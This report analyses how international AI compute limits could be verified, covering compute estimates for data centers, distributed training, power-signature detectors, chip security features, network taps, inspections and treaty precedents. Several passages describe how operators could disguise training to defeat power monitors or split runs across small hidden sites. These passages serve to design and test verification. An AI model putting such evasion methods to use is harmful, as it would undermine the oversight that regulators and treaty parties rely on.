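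Any reactor fueled with ordinary uranium makes plutonium when it runs, whatever its owner intends. After working out how much it made, an inspector still has to check whether all of it is in the declared fuel, but doesn't need to know what the reactor was used for.

### The most computing a data center can do

The European Commission's hardware formula for training compute also works for a whole data center. Take 100,000 H100e running for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, at 40 percent of peak speed:

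100,000 × (1.979 × 10^15 operations per second) × 0.4 × (7.776 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 6 × 10^26 operations

This speed is for 8-bit numbers, which most of the leading training runs use, as far as Epoch AI knows. Nvidia's data sheet lists twice that speed, but the chip reaches it only by skipping zeros, which doesn't work in most training runs. The H100 is half as fast with 16-bit numbers, which are more precise.

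| Assumptions for 100,000 H100e | Operations in 90 days | Time to reach 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers, 40% utilization | 3 × 10^26 | 2.9 days |
| 8-bit numbers, 40% utilization | 6 × 10^26 | 1.5 days |
| 8-bit numbers, 100% utilization | 1.5 × 10^27 | 14 hours |

Full utilization gives the true upper limit on a facility's computation at 8-bit precision. No large training run gets near that limit, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. A cautious verifier would also have to assume the lowest precision the developer could plausibly use.

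The calculation is most useful for ruling out small sites. At 8-bit precision and 40 percent utilization, a site with fewer than about 4,000 H100e can't perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, within a year. The calculation is much less informative about large sites. The published range for Huawei's data center at Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, which could perform between 2 × 10^26 and 9 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. Even the low end is more than 20 times the European AI Act's threshold of 10^25. A more accurate count of Horinger's chips would therefore not show whether anyone had trained a model above that threshold there.

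### The same operations can do very different work

The buildings and fans would look the same however the cluster used the 6 × 10^26 operations in the example. It could train one very large model, train sixty models at the European threshold, or run thousands of small experiments. It could also serve users instead. A model with 300 billion parameters would need about two operations per parameter for each token, so at the same utilization the cluster could produce about 10^15 tokens, or a trillion answers of a thousand tokens each.

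Secret tenants also complicate any rule about the size of a training run. A site with a million H100e could perform 6 × 10^27 operations in 90 days. If ten tenants shared it equally, none could exceed 6 × 10^26 there, but if nine of them were subsidiaries or partners of the tenth, a single developer could use the whole site for one run. Inspectors might be able to learn this from the landlord's contracts, but not from satellite images.

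Renting across borders causes a similar problem for national limits. A country's developers can use chips abroad, and its data centers can serve foreign customers, so its developers could have used either more or less capacity than the country has on its territory.

### Training across several sites

Ruling out small data centers works only if they can't pool their chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. They expect most large runs to stay in a few big data centers if nothing forbids them, but think a state evading a ban might spread the work across many sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100e each would match the 100,000 in the example. At the efficiency of the largest American sites, each would need only about 4 to 6 megawatts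 of IT power, so a search like Epoch AI's could easily miss them.

The main technical obstacle to splitting training across sites is communication. In ordinary training, every group of chips processes some of the data at each step and then shares its proposed changes to the model's parameters. For a model with 300 billion parameters, at two bytes per change, one exchange involves 600 gigabytes. If the sites shared changes after every step, at one step per second, each would need a connection of about 5 terabits per second. If each site worked alone for 500 steps before sharing, an average of about 10 gigabits per second would be enough, and companies can lease lines of that speed.

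Google DeepMind tested this approach in 2023 with a method called DiLoCo. Eight groups of chips communicated 500 times less than usual and produced models about as good as those from ordinary training, but the models had at most 400 million parameters. In November 2024 the company Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model it had trained on a trillion tokens. The company used as many as 112 H100 chips at a time, on three continents, and kept them computing 83 percent of the time. By the usual formula, the run took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than 1/150 of the European threshold.

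Developers have also trained much larger models across several data centers they control. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, this way. Google did this openly and over its own fast network, so it doesn't show that a state could do the same secretly over ordinary lines. But INTELLECT-1 shows that distance alone doesn't prevent joint training, and a state that wanted secrecy might accept a slower run.

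For this reason, among others, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden data centers. Someone who has registered all the chips at twenty small sites can add up the total, even if no single site looks important.

### Recognizing training from its power use

Chips draw power differently in training and in inference, so a power meter at a data center might show which one is running. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes how training can keep thousands of chips near full power for days or months, with abrupt dips in which the whole site's power falls toward 20 to 25 percent within seconds and then recovers. During inference, power varies with users' requests.

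Large training runs also have a faster rhythm. About once a second, all the chips calculate together at high power and then exchange results at lower power. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that looks for this rhythm in a whole facility's power draw. The rhythm drifts because chips overheat and network links slow down, so the detector tracks it over time using a technique developed for sonar.

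Kimpson and colleagues tested the detector on simulated data centers where one main job, either a training run or inference, used 90 percent of the computing power and several small training jobs ran in the background. They generated 200 five-minute recordings of each kind of main job for every amount of drift. With the false alarm rate set at 1 percent, the detector caught every training run when the drift was moderate and 96 percent when it was extreme. A simpler detector that looked for a fixed rhythm caught 98 percent with no drift but only 59 percent with a little drift.

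The meter needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Electricity bills and satellite thermal images are useless for this purpose, so the verifier has to install a meter at the site and protect it from tampering.

With a false alarm rate of 1 percent, a data center that did nothing wrong would still set off the alarm about three times a day if it were tested in each of the day's 288 five-minute periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also calculated results for a full day of observation, with a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent. A verifier who ran that test every day at each of the 99 sites on Epoch AI's list would still expect about 36 false alarms a year. That might be manageable if the verifier responded to each one with a few questions rather than an accusation.

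They also simulated eight ways an operator might disguise training, and only one defeated the detector. At its strongest, that disguise hid up to 73 percent of the five-minute periods, but the day-long test still caught at least 87 percent of the runs. In small-scale training experiments, the disguise required 93 to 267 percent more compute to produce an equally good model. A run might last 90 days, which gives the detector many more chances to catch it, though a disguise that works on the first day could well work on the others.

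The test used no measurements from a real data center, so the results depend on how realistic the simulation is. The detector responds to the rhythm and not to training itself, so other equipment or software with a similar cycle can set it off. The simulation also doesn't include a site with enough energy storage to smooth out its power use completely.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested real hardware, but only one chip, an Nvidia H200. They clamped a probe around its power cables and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of seventeen AI models in training and inference, and of 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, including for models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was the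 chip updating the model's parameters, which never happens in inference.

Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded 680 examples of training disguised as inference by four methods. They taught the software to recognize three of the methods and tested it on the fourth, repeating this until they had tested it on all four. The software caught at least 99 percent of the training disguised by three of the methods, but only 48 to 88 percent of the training disguised by the other. Adding a rule raised that rate to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

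An inspector could get similar data more easily from the chip's own sensors. Gargiulo and Kulp cite an earlier study by Rahman and Tajdari that used this method and was 98.2 percent accurate on average, but only 42.6 percent accurate against the most effective disguise. But the operator's software reads those sensors, so a dishonest operator could replay old data from a permitted task.

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that sorting workloads by power would probably be difficult against a well-resourced state. The newer studies suggest that this was too pessimistic for operators who don't try to hide their workloads, and that hiding them could take substantial resources. Neither study tested a whole data center whose owner had a government's resources and months to prepare. Baker and colleagues treat power sensors as one layer of a larger system, and an inspector would still need to know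 how much power a declared task should use.

Meters might also help detect training spread across several sites, because the chips inside each site probably still work in step even if the sites rarely communicate. But the verifier would have to find every site, including the small ones, and install a meter at each.

Developers now improve models with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Producing the answers is inference, and it can happen on different chips from those that update the model. An agreement that counted only chips with the power pattern of training could therefore miss much of the compute that went into the model, even if every such chip were detected.

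### The threshold moves

The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has changed little in eighty years. With too little plutonium, too many neutrons escape before they can cause another fission. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg, and the US Department of Energy has since declassified the statement that 4 kg is hypothetically enough. As far as the public knows, better designs have therefore lowered the requirement by only about a third.

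AI has no comparable floor, because better algorithms and data keep reducing the operations needed to train a model of a given ability. An Epoch AI study of language models from 2012 to 2023 estimated that the compute needed to train a model to a given performance halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in two years. Training it in 90 days would then take about 2,000 H100e, down from about 16,000.

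Prices have fallen even faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in math, science and games has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a difficult science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The rate of decline varies by subject, from 7-fold a year for some games to 19-fold for some math problems. It also slows over time, from about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score to about 5-fold two years later.

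Roodman and Bye measured the price of using a finished model, in dollars per question, not the operations needed to train it, so dividing a training threshold by 13 every year would be a mistake. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a somewhat slower fall in price, of 5-fold to 10-fold a year, and attributes it to economic forces as well as better hardware and algorithms. A price war between two AI companies, for example, could make answers cheaper without changing how either trains its models.

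Developers can also spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 60 trillion tokens takes as many operations as training one with 300 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens, but the smaller model costs roughly a tenth as much to run. If the smaller model needed even more training to match the larger one, its training would use more compute than the larger model's, but each answer would still cost less.

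Even the fall in prices depends heavily on how it is measured. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses 21,024 listed prices for 3,208 models. Prices for the same models fell by about 10 percent a year, and prices adjusted for quality fell by about 52 percent. The price per completed task stopped falling, because newer models use many more tokens to reason. The quality-adjusted figure means prices roughly halve each year, much less than a 13-fold fall. Roodman and Bye track only the cheapest model that reaches a given score, which may be closer to what a verifier needs to know, since a state evading a rule could also choose the cheapest model.

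The amount of work that a stock of chips can do has also grown faster than the number of operations it can perform. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity at 8-bit precision grew 2.6-fold. Under a fixed cap on operations, agents could therefore have done about 1.8 times as much work at the end of that year as at the start.

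### What METR learned inside Anthropic

To keep a compute limit up to date, a verifier would need to know how fast AI research is advancing, and much of that research happens inside a few companies. The most detailed outside look so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

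Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, for this estimate, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, and they held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of the company data it could see, including the compute used for different kinds of training, benchmark scores of unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model.

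METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure drops to 1.4 if METR includes other developers' models. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

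Readers can't check much of the reasoning because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could publish its main conclusions and say which depended on redacted evidence. Even with full access, METR found that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

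According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had already published an estimate of about 1.7, and adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9. Someone who looked only at released models could have argued that there had been a single jump and no lasting acceleration, but the internal models made that argument much harder to defend. Outsiders have little basis for predicting whether the acceleration will continue, because the analysis of what might slow the research down is redacted.

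Internal data can also change an assessment of compliance. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the company's August report and other non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

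Neither satellite images nor a count of chips would have shown any of this. AI models doing research run inference on the same chips that serve customers. Someone using power measurements might correctly classify the work as inference without learning that it was helping to build the next model.

METR's access was also less secure than an IAEA inspector's, because it depended on an invitation from Anthropic, which kept the right to redact what METR published. A treaty verifier would need a right to similar evidence. Some of its inspectors might come from a rival country whose AI developers could use the information that Anthropic withheld.

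## Designing verification for AI

A treaty could give a verifier the right of access that METR lacked at Anthropic. But copying nuclear safeguards would not work well for AI, because counting chips is much easier than checking what people do with them.

### What owners would declare

A register of buildings would not be enough, because owners can upgrade chips unseen and split training across small sites. The register should also list each chip's identifier, owner and location. It should still list buildings, because inspectors need to know where to go and a building's power supply limits how many chips can run there.

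Compute roughly triples each year, so yearly declarations would miss most of the growth. Owners could instead report each change as it happens. The factory would register each new chip, and the buyer and seller would both report every later transfer, so that a false report from one would conflict with the other's. A company would give notice when it decided to build a large data center, as the IAEA has asked states to do for nuclear plants since 1992.

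Owners would also have to declare what the chips are doing, because neither a chip count nor a satellite image shows this.

Checking declarations will not reveal a site that nobody declared, as the IAEA learned in Iraq. The search for hidden sites needs its own staff, who would start from evidence the suspected state does not control, such as foreign suppliers' sales records and intelligence tips. They would also need the right to visit undeclared places at short notice.

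### Four claims to test

Baker and colleagues organize these tasks into a framework they adapted from one the IAEA uses. Companies that own or use thousands of high-end chips would make confidential declarations, and the verifier would then test four claims (the framework's "subgoals").

| Subgoal | Claim | How it could be false | A nuclear equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | The declared work happened as described | A developer declares one model and trains another | Fuel records that do not match the fuel |
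| 1B | The declared work follows the rules | A developer honestly declares a model that skipped a required test | A plant that openly enriches beyond an agreed limit |
| 2A | Known data centers did no other large-scale work | An operator runs a secret job alongside the declared ones | Secret plutonium production in a declared reactor |
| 2B | Nobody has a large hidden stock of chips | A state fills an undeclared data center | Syria's reactor at Al Kibar |

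If all four claims are true, no large-scale computing has broken the rules. But a cheater needs only one of them to be false, and will choose the one that the verifier is worst at testing. If a verifier has a 95 percent chance of catching a violation of any of three claims but a 20 percent chance for the fourth, it has only about a 20 percent chance of catching a careful cheater. A state could also split a violation between a known site and a hidden one, keeping each part below the limit. To deal with this, Baker and colleagues suggest a lower threshold for each claim, perhaps half the overall limit.

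They then describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle test all four claims. Three rely on technology (chip security features, network taps and physical sensors) and three on people (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence).

### Security features in the chips

Many chips already have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved system software. That software could record what a chip does and sign the record with a secret key that the owner can't read. A signed certificate could then show which code and data produced a model. If the software recorded everything, the owner could not leave out a forbidden job. To deal with hidden data centers, chips could also slow down unless they regularly received permission to continue.

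A related feature, Confidential Computing, protects the owner's secrets. The developer and the verifier both send encrypted data to a program that they have read in advance. The chip runs the program and releases only the signed result. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this for safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined.

Limiting how much the verifier's program can output protects the model itself. A model with 300 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 4.8 trillion bits, so a thousand pass-or-fail results, at one bit each, could reveal almost none of it. But a thousand bits can hold a sentence, which could give away a valuable research idea. Developers would therefore want to see the program before it ran and to keep the number of results small.

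The main unsolved problem is that the chips may not be secure. According to Intel, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these security features. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after making the chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. An agreement between the United States and China would also require each government to trust security features that the other country's companies might have designed.

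Chips that need permission to run create a different danger, because whoever grants the permission could shut down a rival's AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any such action. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds no prototype of a system in which several parties must approve a training run, and notes that designers have yet to decide what happens if one party doesn't reply. Another option is to let the verifier see every permission without being able to refuse one.

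### Network taps

A network tap is a separate device that copies data as it passes between chips or servers. The verifier would take a random sample of the copies and check whether they fit the declared work. A mismatch could mean that the declaration was false or that the operator was running something else. Unlike security features, taps can work with chips already in use, and a company with no interest in the chips' speed could make the taps.

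The owner will worry that a tap is a spying device. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya proposes keeping each tap simple enough for the owner to inspect and leaving the complicated analysis to a separate cluster. The owner could also split the light in the tap's outgoing fiber to see everything the tap sends.

The analysis would need computers that both sides trust, which may not exist. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) avoids this requirement by having the owner and the verifier each bring their own computer. Both computers repeat some of the declared work, and the two sides compare the results and release them in a controlled way. A false result from one side's computer would not match the result from the other's.

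Repeating a small part of a training run can be enough to check it. Suppose a developer divides a run into 10,000 segments, saves the model after each, and falsifies 5 percent of them. A verifier that picks 60 segments at random has a 95 percent chance of picking at least one false one. Those 60 segments are 0.6 percent of the run, so checking a run on 100,000 chips would take about 600 chips for the same length of time. This assumes that the verifier recognizes a false segment when it repeats one. Two honest runs can differ slightly because of rounding, and a dishonest developer could try to invent segments that look right. Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes as an open problem.

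Another design records fingerprints of the data instead of the data itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that captures everything entering and leaving a cluster and calculates a short code, called a hash, from it. If the verifier later asks about a certain hour, the owner supplies that hour's data, and a matching hash shows that nobody has changed it. An earlier version, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), explicitly excludes undeclared data centers, since a gateway can monitor only a cluster where it is installed.

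The most thorough taps would sit between individual chips, but manufacturers often package the network hardware with the chip, so installing taps there would mean redesigning that hardware. Taps farther from the chips are easier to add but miss some of the traffic, and no tap can read encrypted data unless the owner shares the key.

### Power meters and a balance of compute

Physical sensors record power, temperature or electromagnetic signals. As the tests of power meters have shown, such signals can often distinguish training from inference. Baker and colleagues treat that distinction as only a supplement because it doesn't show which model the developer trained or whether the training was allowed. Their third layer uses the sensors for accounting:

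Unexplained compute = compute the chips performed − compute in the declared work

The verifier would estimate the first term from the sensors and the second from the declarations, after rerunning samples of the declared work. A secret job would make the chips use more power than the declared work needed, or make that work seem unusually slow. Sensors reveal much less about a developer's code than network taps do, and they can be simple devices with no internet connection. The declarations contain the secrets, so the verifier would examine them on a guarded cluster that it runs, while the owner controls what information leaves.

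This calculation has the same weakness as the material balance at a reprocessing plant, because the measurement error grows with the size of the site. Suppose the sensors measure compute to within 5 percent. At a site that performs 6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, 3 × 10^25 operations could go undeclared without being detected, which is three times the threshold in the European AI Act. At a site ten times as large, a run three times the size of California's threshold of 10^26 could go undetected. Enforcing the same limit at a larger data center therefore requires more accurate sensors.

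Baker and colleagues think a verifier might need a sensor for every chip, and therefore millions of sensors, to keep the error fairly small. Using one sensor per rack would be much cheaper but less precise. With 72 chips in a rack, a site with 100,000 chips would need only about 1,400 sensors.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

The other three layers depend on people, so states could introduce them without waiting for new hardware. In a whistleblower program, employees would see some of what their company had declared and could tell the verifier privately if it was false. Baker and colleagues propose regular in-person meetings, so that an employer or government could not easily keep staff away. They also suggest anonymous reporting and financial rewards. To protect trade secrets, the program could limit reports to an agreed list of subjects.

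A large AI project involves many people who could report a violation to a verifier. OpenAI named 85 core contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 712 for Gemini. If each of 85 people had an independent 2 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 82 percent. With ten people, it would be 18 percent. This calculation overstates the chance if a state chooses loyal staff and watches them, because their decisions would not be independent. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will need to know about any one project.

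Interviews can reveal a violation that nobody meant to disclose. Inspectors would ask several employees about the same declared work and look for contradictions. An agreed list of questions would protect unrelated secrets, as with whistleblowing. A well-prepared group might still lie consistently. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

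National intelligence agencies can test all four claims without the suspected state's cooperation, using human sources, intercepted messages and hacking. No agreed rule protects the inspected party's secrets from these agencies. The agencies also have secrets to protect, so a government may be unable to show other states how it knows about a violation. Countries with weaker agencies would have to rely on countries with stronger ones, although rivals in an agreement would each have good reason to expose the other's violations.

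These layers are not fully independent, because a small, loyal and isolated team could defeat whistleblower programs, interviews and human sources alike. Three independent methods that each had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation would together have an 87.5 percent chance, but the combined chance is lower if the methods tend to fail together. Combining one of these three layers with a technical one is probably more useful than combining all three, especially since anyone who tampered with the technical equipment would need helpers.

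### Satellites as a supplement

Baker and colleagues list satellite images among 15 supplementary methods, which they consider too narrow or too easy to evade to fully test any of the claims. The list also includes financial audits, suppliers' records, security cameras and checks of a building's design during construction. This classification makes sense for rules about models and data, but not for a simple cap on the size of data centers.

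Supplementary evidence can still make cheating harder. A state that hides a data center from satellites has to accept a more unusual or expensive design, and may need specialist contractors who could reveal the project. Inspectors can also use images of unexplained buildings to decide where to go. Epoch AI's list would be a useful starting point, but inspectors would have to search beyond it because it probably covers about half of the world's AI compute.

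### Tests since 2025

Engineers have begun to build parts of these systems, mostly one at a time. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, by the technology company Lucid Computing, describes an 18-month project that will combine several of them. The project's first design checks a server's software before it starts, measures power, restricts network traffic and compares the results with a signed description of the job. Lucid expects to learn a lot from attempts to defeat the system. It cites a status report by the hardware company Amodo that ranks this kind of testing among the least developed parts of the field.

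That gap is serious because a method that works with an honest operator may fail against a dishonest one. Researchers tested the power detectors described earlier against deliberate disguises, but only in simulations or on a single chip.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues for accepting imperfect equipment. A state that cheats while remaining in an agreement wants to avoid discovery, so a verification system only has to ensure that any evasion is very likely to be detected or too small to matter. This standard is sensible, and nuclear inspectors use a similar one when they look for the loss of a significant quantity of nuclear material. But the amount of compute that is too small to matter shrinks as algorithms improve, so equipment that meets the standard today may not meet it in three years.

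### Rules that make verification easier

Arms control negotiators sometimes wrote rules mainly to make the weapons themselves easier to identify or count.

SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, required visible differences between certain bombers that were otherwise alike. The United States added rounded extensions to the wing roots of B-52s that carried cruise missiles, so that Soviet satellites could identify them. The 1987 INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed a longer-range one that looked similar. Up to six times a year, the United States could ask the Soviet Union to open the shelter roofs at bases for the permitted missile and bring the launchers outside, where satellites could photograph them. START I, signed in 1991, kept mobile launchers in small restricted areas except for purposes such as training and maintenance. A launcher anywhere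 else without a good explanation was a sign of a violation.

The INF Treaty also let each side station inspectors at one of the other's factories. For thirteen years, thirty Americans lived beside a missile plant in Votkinsk, Russia, and checked what left its gate, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. A similar arrangement would suit a chip factory, because all its chips have to leave through a few doors.

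Proposals for verifying AI agreements would keep AI chips in separate buildings from other computing equipment, and away from military sites. Inspectors would not have to work out which racks the agreement covered, and nobody could refuse them entry to protect unrelated military secrets. This would be less convenient for governments, and armed forces that wanted their own AI chips would probably object. But exempting military data centers would give anyone planning a forbidden training run a place to hide it.

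A rule could also limit what a data center is able to do. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which limits on the connections between chips separated training from inference. It also reports that Amodo has built a prototype of such a limit.

Ordinary training of a model with 300 billion parameters requires exchanges of about 600 gigabytes. Over a connection limited to 1 gigabit per second, each exchange would take 80 minutes. The same connection could carry roughly 30,000 answers to users every second, assuming a thousand tokens per answer and about four bytes per token. An inference site could serve many customers through connections that would make training impractically slow, provided each group of chips was large enough to run the whole model.

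Such a limit would prevent an operator from switching a site from inference to training just by loading different software. Inspectors would have to check that nobody had added a faster cable, which is much simpler than working out what the chips are calculating. The limit would be weaker against reinforcement learning, because the answers that one site sends to another for training are no larger than other answers.

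*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) defines a compute threshold as the amount of compute above which a violation becomes possible, so a verifier has to account for everything larger. A low threshold covers more of the dangerous work but requires the verifier to find much smaller groups of chips. The paper considers only technical feasibility and excludes consumer chips and legal, commercial and sovereignty problems.

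### A draft treaty with a very low limit

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban's threshold is a hundredth of the size at which California's law begins to require reports.

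To enforce this, the draft would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. At 8-bit precision and 40 percent utilization, 16 H100s would take about nine days to perform 10^22 operations and two and a half years to perform 10^24. The limit would make a banned run very slow on a single cluster of this size but would not prevent a smaller run that required approval.

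Sixteen H100s fit in two servers and use about as much electricity as a small shop. No satellite search could find them, so enforcement would depend on tracking chips. Coalition governments would use supply records, mandatory reports, inspections, whistleblowers, and their police and intelligence agencies to locate existing chips. Baker and colleagues, by contrast, designed their framework for thousands of chips, partly to avoid intruding on small users. The institute's limit would be easier for a state to break without anyone noticing, although a single violation would achieve less.

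The draft also restricts research on better AI algorithms, because they could make a training run below the limit dangerous. This restriction is probably the hardest part to verify. Researchers can work on an idea without a large cluster, so the draft relies mainly on interviews and whistleblowers here. The restriction would also give governments a reason to question scientists about what they think and write, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

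Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its lead, verification might leak sensitive information, and some of the new powers could help authoritarian governments. They consider these drawbacks worth accepting to avoid extinction. A reader who thinks the risk of extinction is much smaller than they do could accept all their technical arguments and still reject the treaty.

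### Who would inspect?

Under the institute's draft, the United States and China would initially form an executive council, which could add other powerful states. This would allow quick decisions and give the countries with the most advanced AI a central role. It would also let two governments set rules for everyone else's computers. An agency modeled on the IAEA would have a wider membership and its own inspectors, but its members might take longer to agree.

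Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a third arrangement. They would leave the IAEA out of AI and create a new organization modeled on the one that enforces the chemical weapons ban, which has long experience inspecting private companies.

| | Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft | Andersson Sundén and colleagues' proposal | IAEA safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who governs | The United States and China at first | Members of a new international organization | Member states, through a 35-country board |
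| Who checks | Coalition inspectors, plus American and Chinese agencies | The organization's own inspectors | The IAEA's own inspectors |
| Routine evidence | Chip tracking and monitored data centers | Power-grid data, chip exports, patterns of cloud use and voluntary data from companies | Reports on material, seals, cameras and visits |
| What leads to an extra inspection | Intelligence and other evidence of undeclared chips | An anomaly in the data or a member's request | Unanswered questions about a declaration |

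The proposal would make some inspections automatic. Treaties often let one state demand an inspection of another, but states rarely do so, particularly against a country with a powerful ally. If unusual computing activity automatically triggered an inspection, no government would have to make an accusation. But there would be false alarms like those in the power tests, so an automatic request for an explanation would be easier to sustain than an automatic visit.

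Staffing is another problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues give salaries of $80,000 to $130,000 for nuclear and chemical inspectors, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI companies. A hundred inspectors at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, which is affordable next to a $44 billion data center. Persuading member states to pay ten times the usual salary may be harder, as may stopping inspectors from taking jobs at the companies they have inspected.

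### What past treaties suggest

The proposal grew out of an analysis that used a database at Uppsala University in Sweden and covered 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In two-party treaties, states inspected each other under 95 percent of the mechanisms, and international institutions supplied the inspectors for only 4.9 percent. In treaties with more parties, international institutions supplied them for 47.4 percent. The last two percentages correspond to 3 of 61 mechanisms and 18 of 38. These are fairly small numbers, and several mechanisms often come from the same treaty.

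All ten clauses that barred interference with national technical means, and all seven bans on concealment, were in two-party treaties. A wider AI treaty could copy them, for example by forbidding members to disguise data centers or block satellite observation. Institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other, which supports the idea of continuous electronic monitoring with visits as a backup.

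*Trust but Quantify*, a second Uppsala project by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored how demanding the inspections were in 31 agreements, from 0 to 100, based on features such as the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. START I scored 58.69 and the INF Treaty 53.74. Treaties on high-risk weapons averaged about 14 points more than those on low-risk weapons, but the Biological Weapons Convention, which covers some of the most dangerous weapons, scored only 18.82. Politics explained many of the exceptions. The United States and the Soviet Union could demand strict checks of each other because both had similar weapons and similar reasons to worry.

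Wan and colleagues chose the weights in the score themselves, and both projects came from a two-day workshop in April 2026, so small differences between treaties' scores mean little. The scores also measure what states agreed to, not whether the agreements worked. The researchers conclude that reporting requirements and inspections triggered by certain events are more likely for AI than deep access to models and training data. They may be right about what governments will accept, but such light checks would leave claims 1A and 2A almost untested, and a government might reasonably refuse to limit its own AI on that basis.

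### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

Andersson Sundén and colleagues see important limits to the comparison with chemical weapons. The nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. An AI inspector therefore has to judge whether a capability is dangerous, not only whether a substance is present. They also expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months, so inspection procedures would go out of date much faster than those for chemical weapons.

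Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, said an IAEA for AI was unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control (Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026)). This objection is strong for finished models, which anyone can copy, but weaker for large training runs, which still need scarce chips from a few factories.

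Baker argued that preparation could reduce the problems of verifying AI agreements to a size that states had managed before, not that nuclear inspections would work for AI unchanged. For example, companies may not want to disclose where their data centers are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Companies may also fear that inspectors will steal secrets, but nuclear inspectors have worked close to secret equipment for decades, with escorts and limits on what they could measure.

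Baker estimated that chip inspections would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less, but the estimate leaves out the cost of designing new security features and of any computing speed lost to them. Baker thought that more research and a narrow set of rules could keep the total close to that of safeguards. If states had to replace millions of insecure chips, however, the total could be several hundred times the IAEA's yearly safeguards budget.

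The history also suggests starting before the equipment is perfect. According to Baker, each of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one. The IAEA at first inspected only research reactors. The United States and the Soviet Union tried on-site inspections for intermediate-range missiles before using them for long-range ones. Baker recommends a limited system for AI with legal powers that states could quickly extend. But the weaker nuclear systems missed major violations, so an early AI system should not be the only protection against a danger that could arrive within months.

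### Government steps in late 2026

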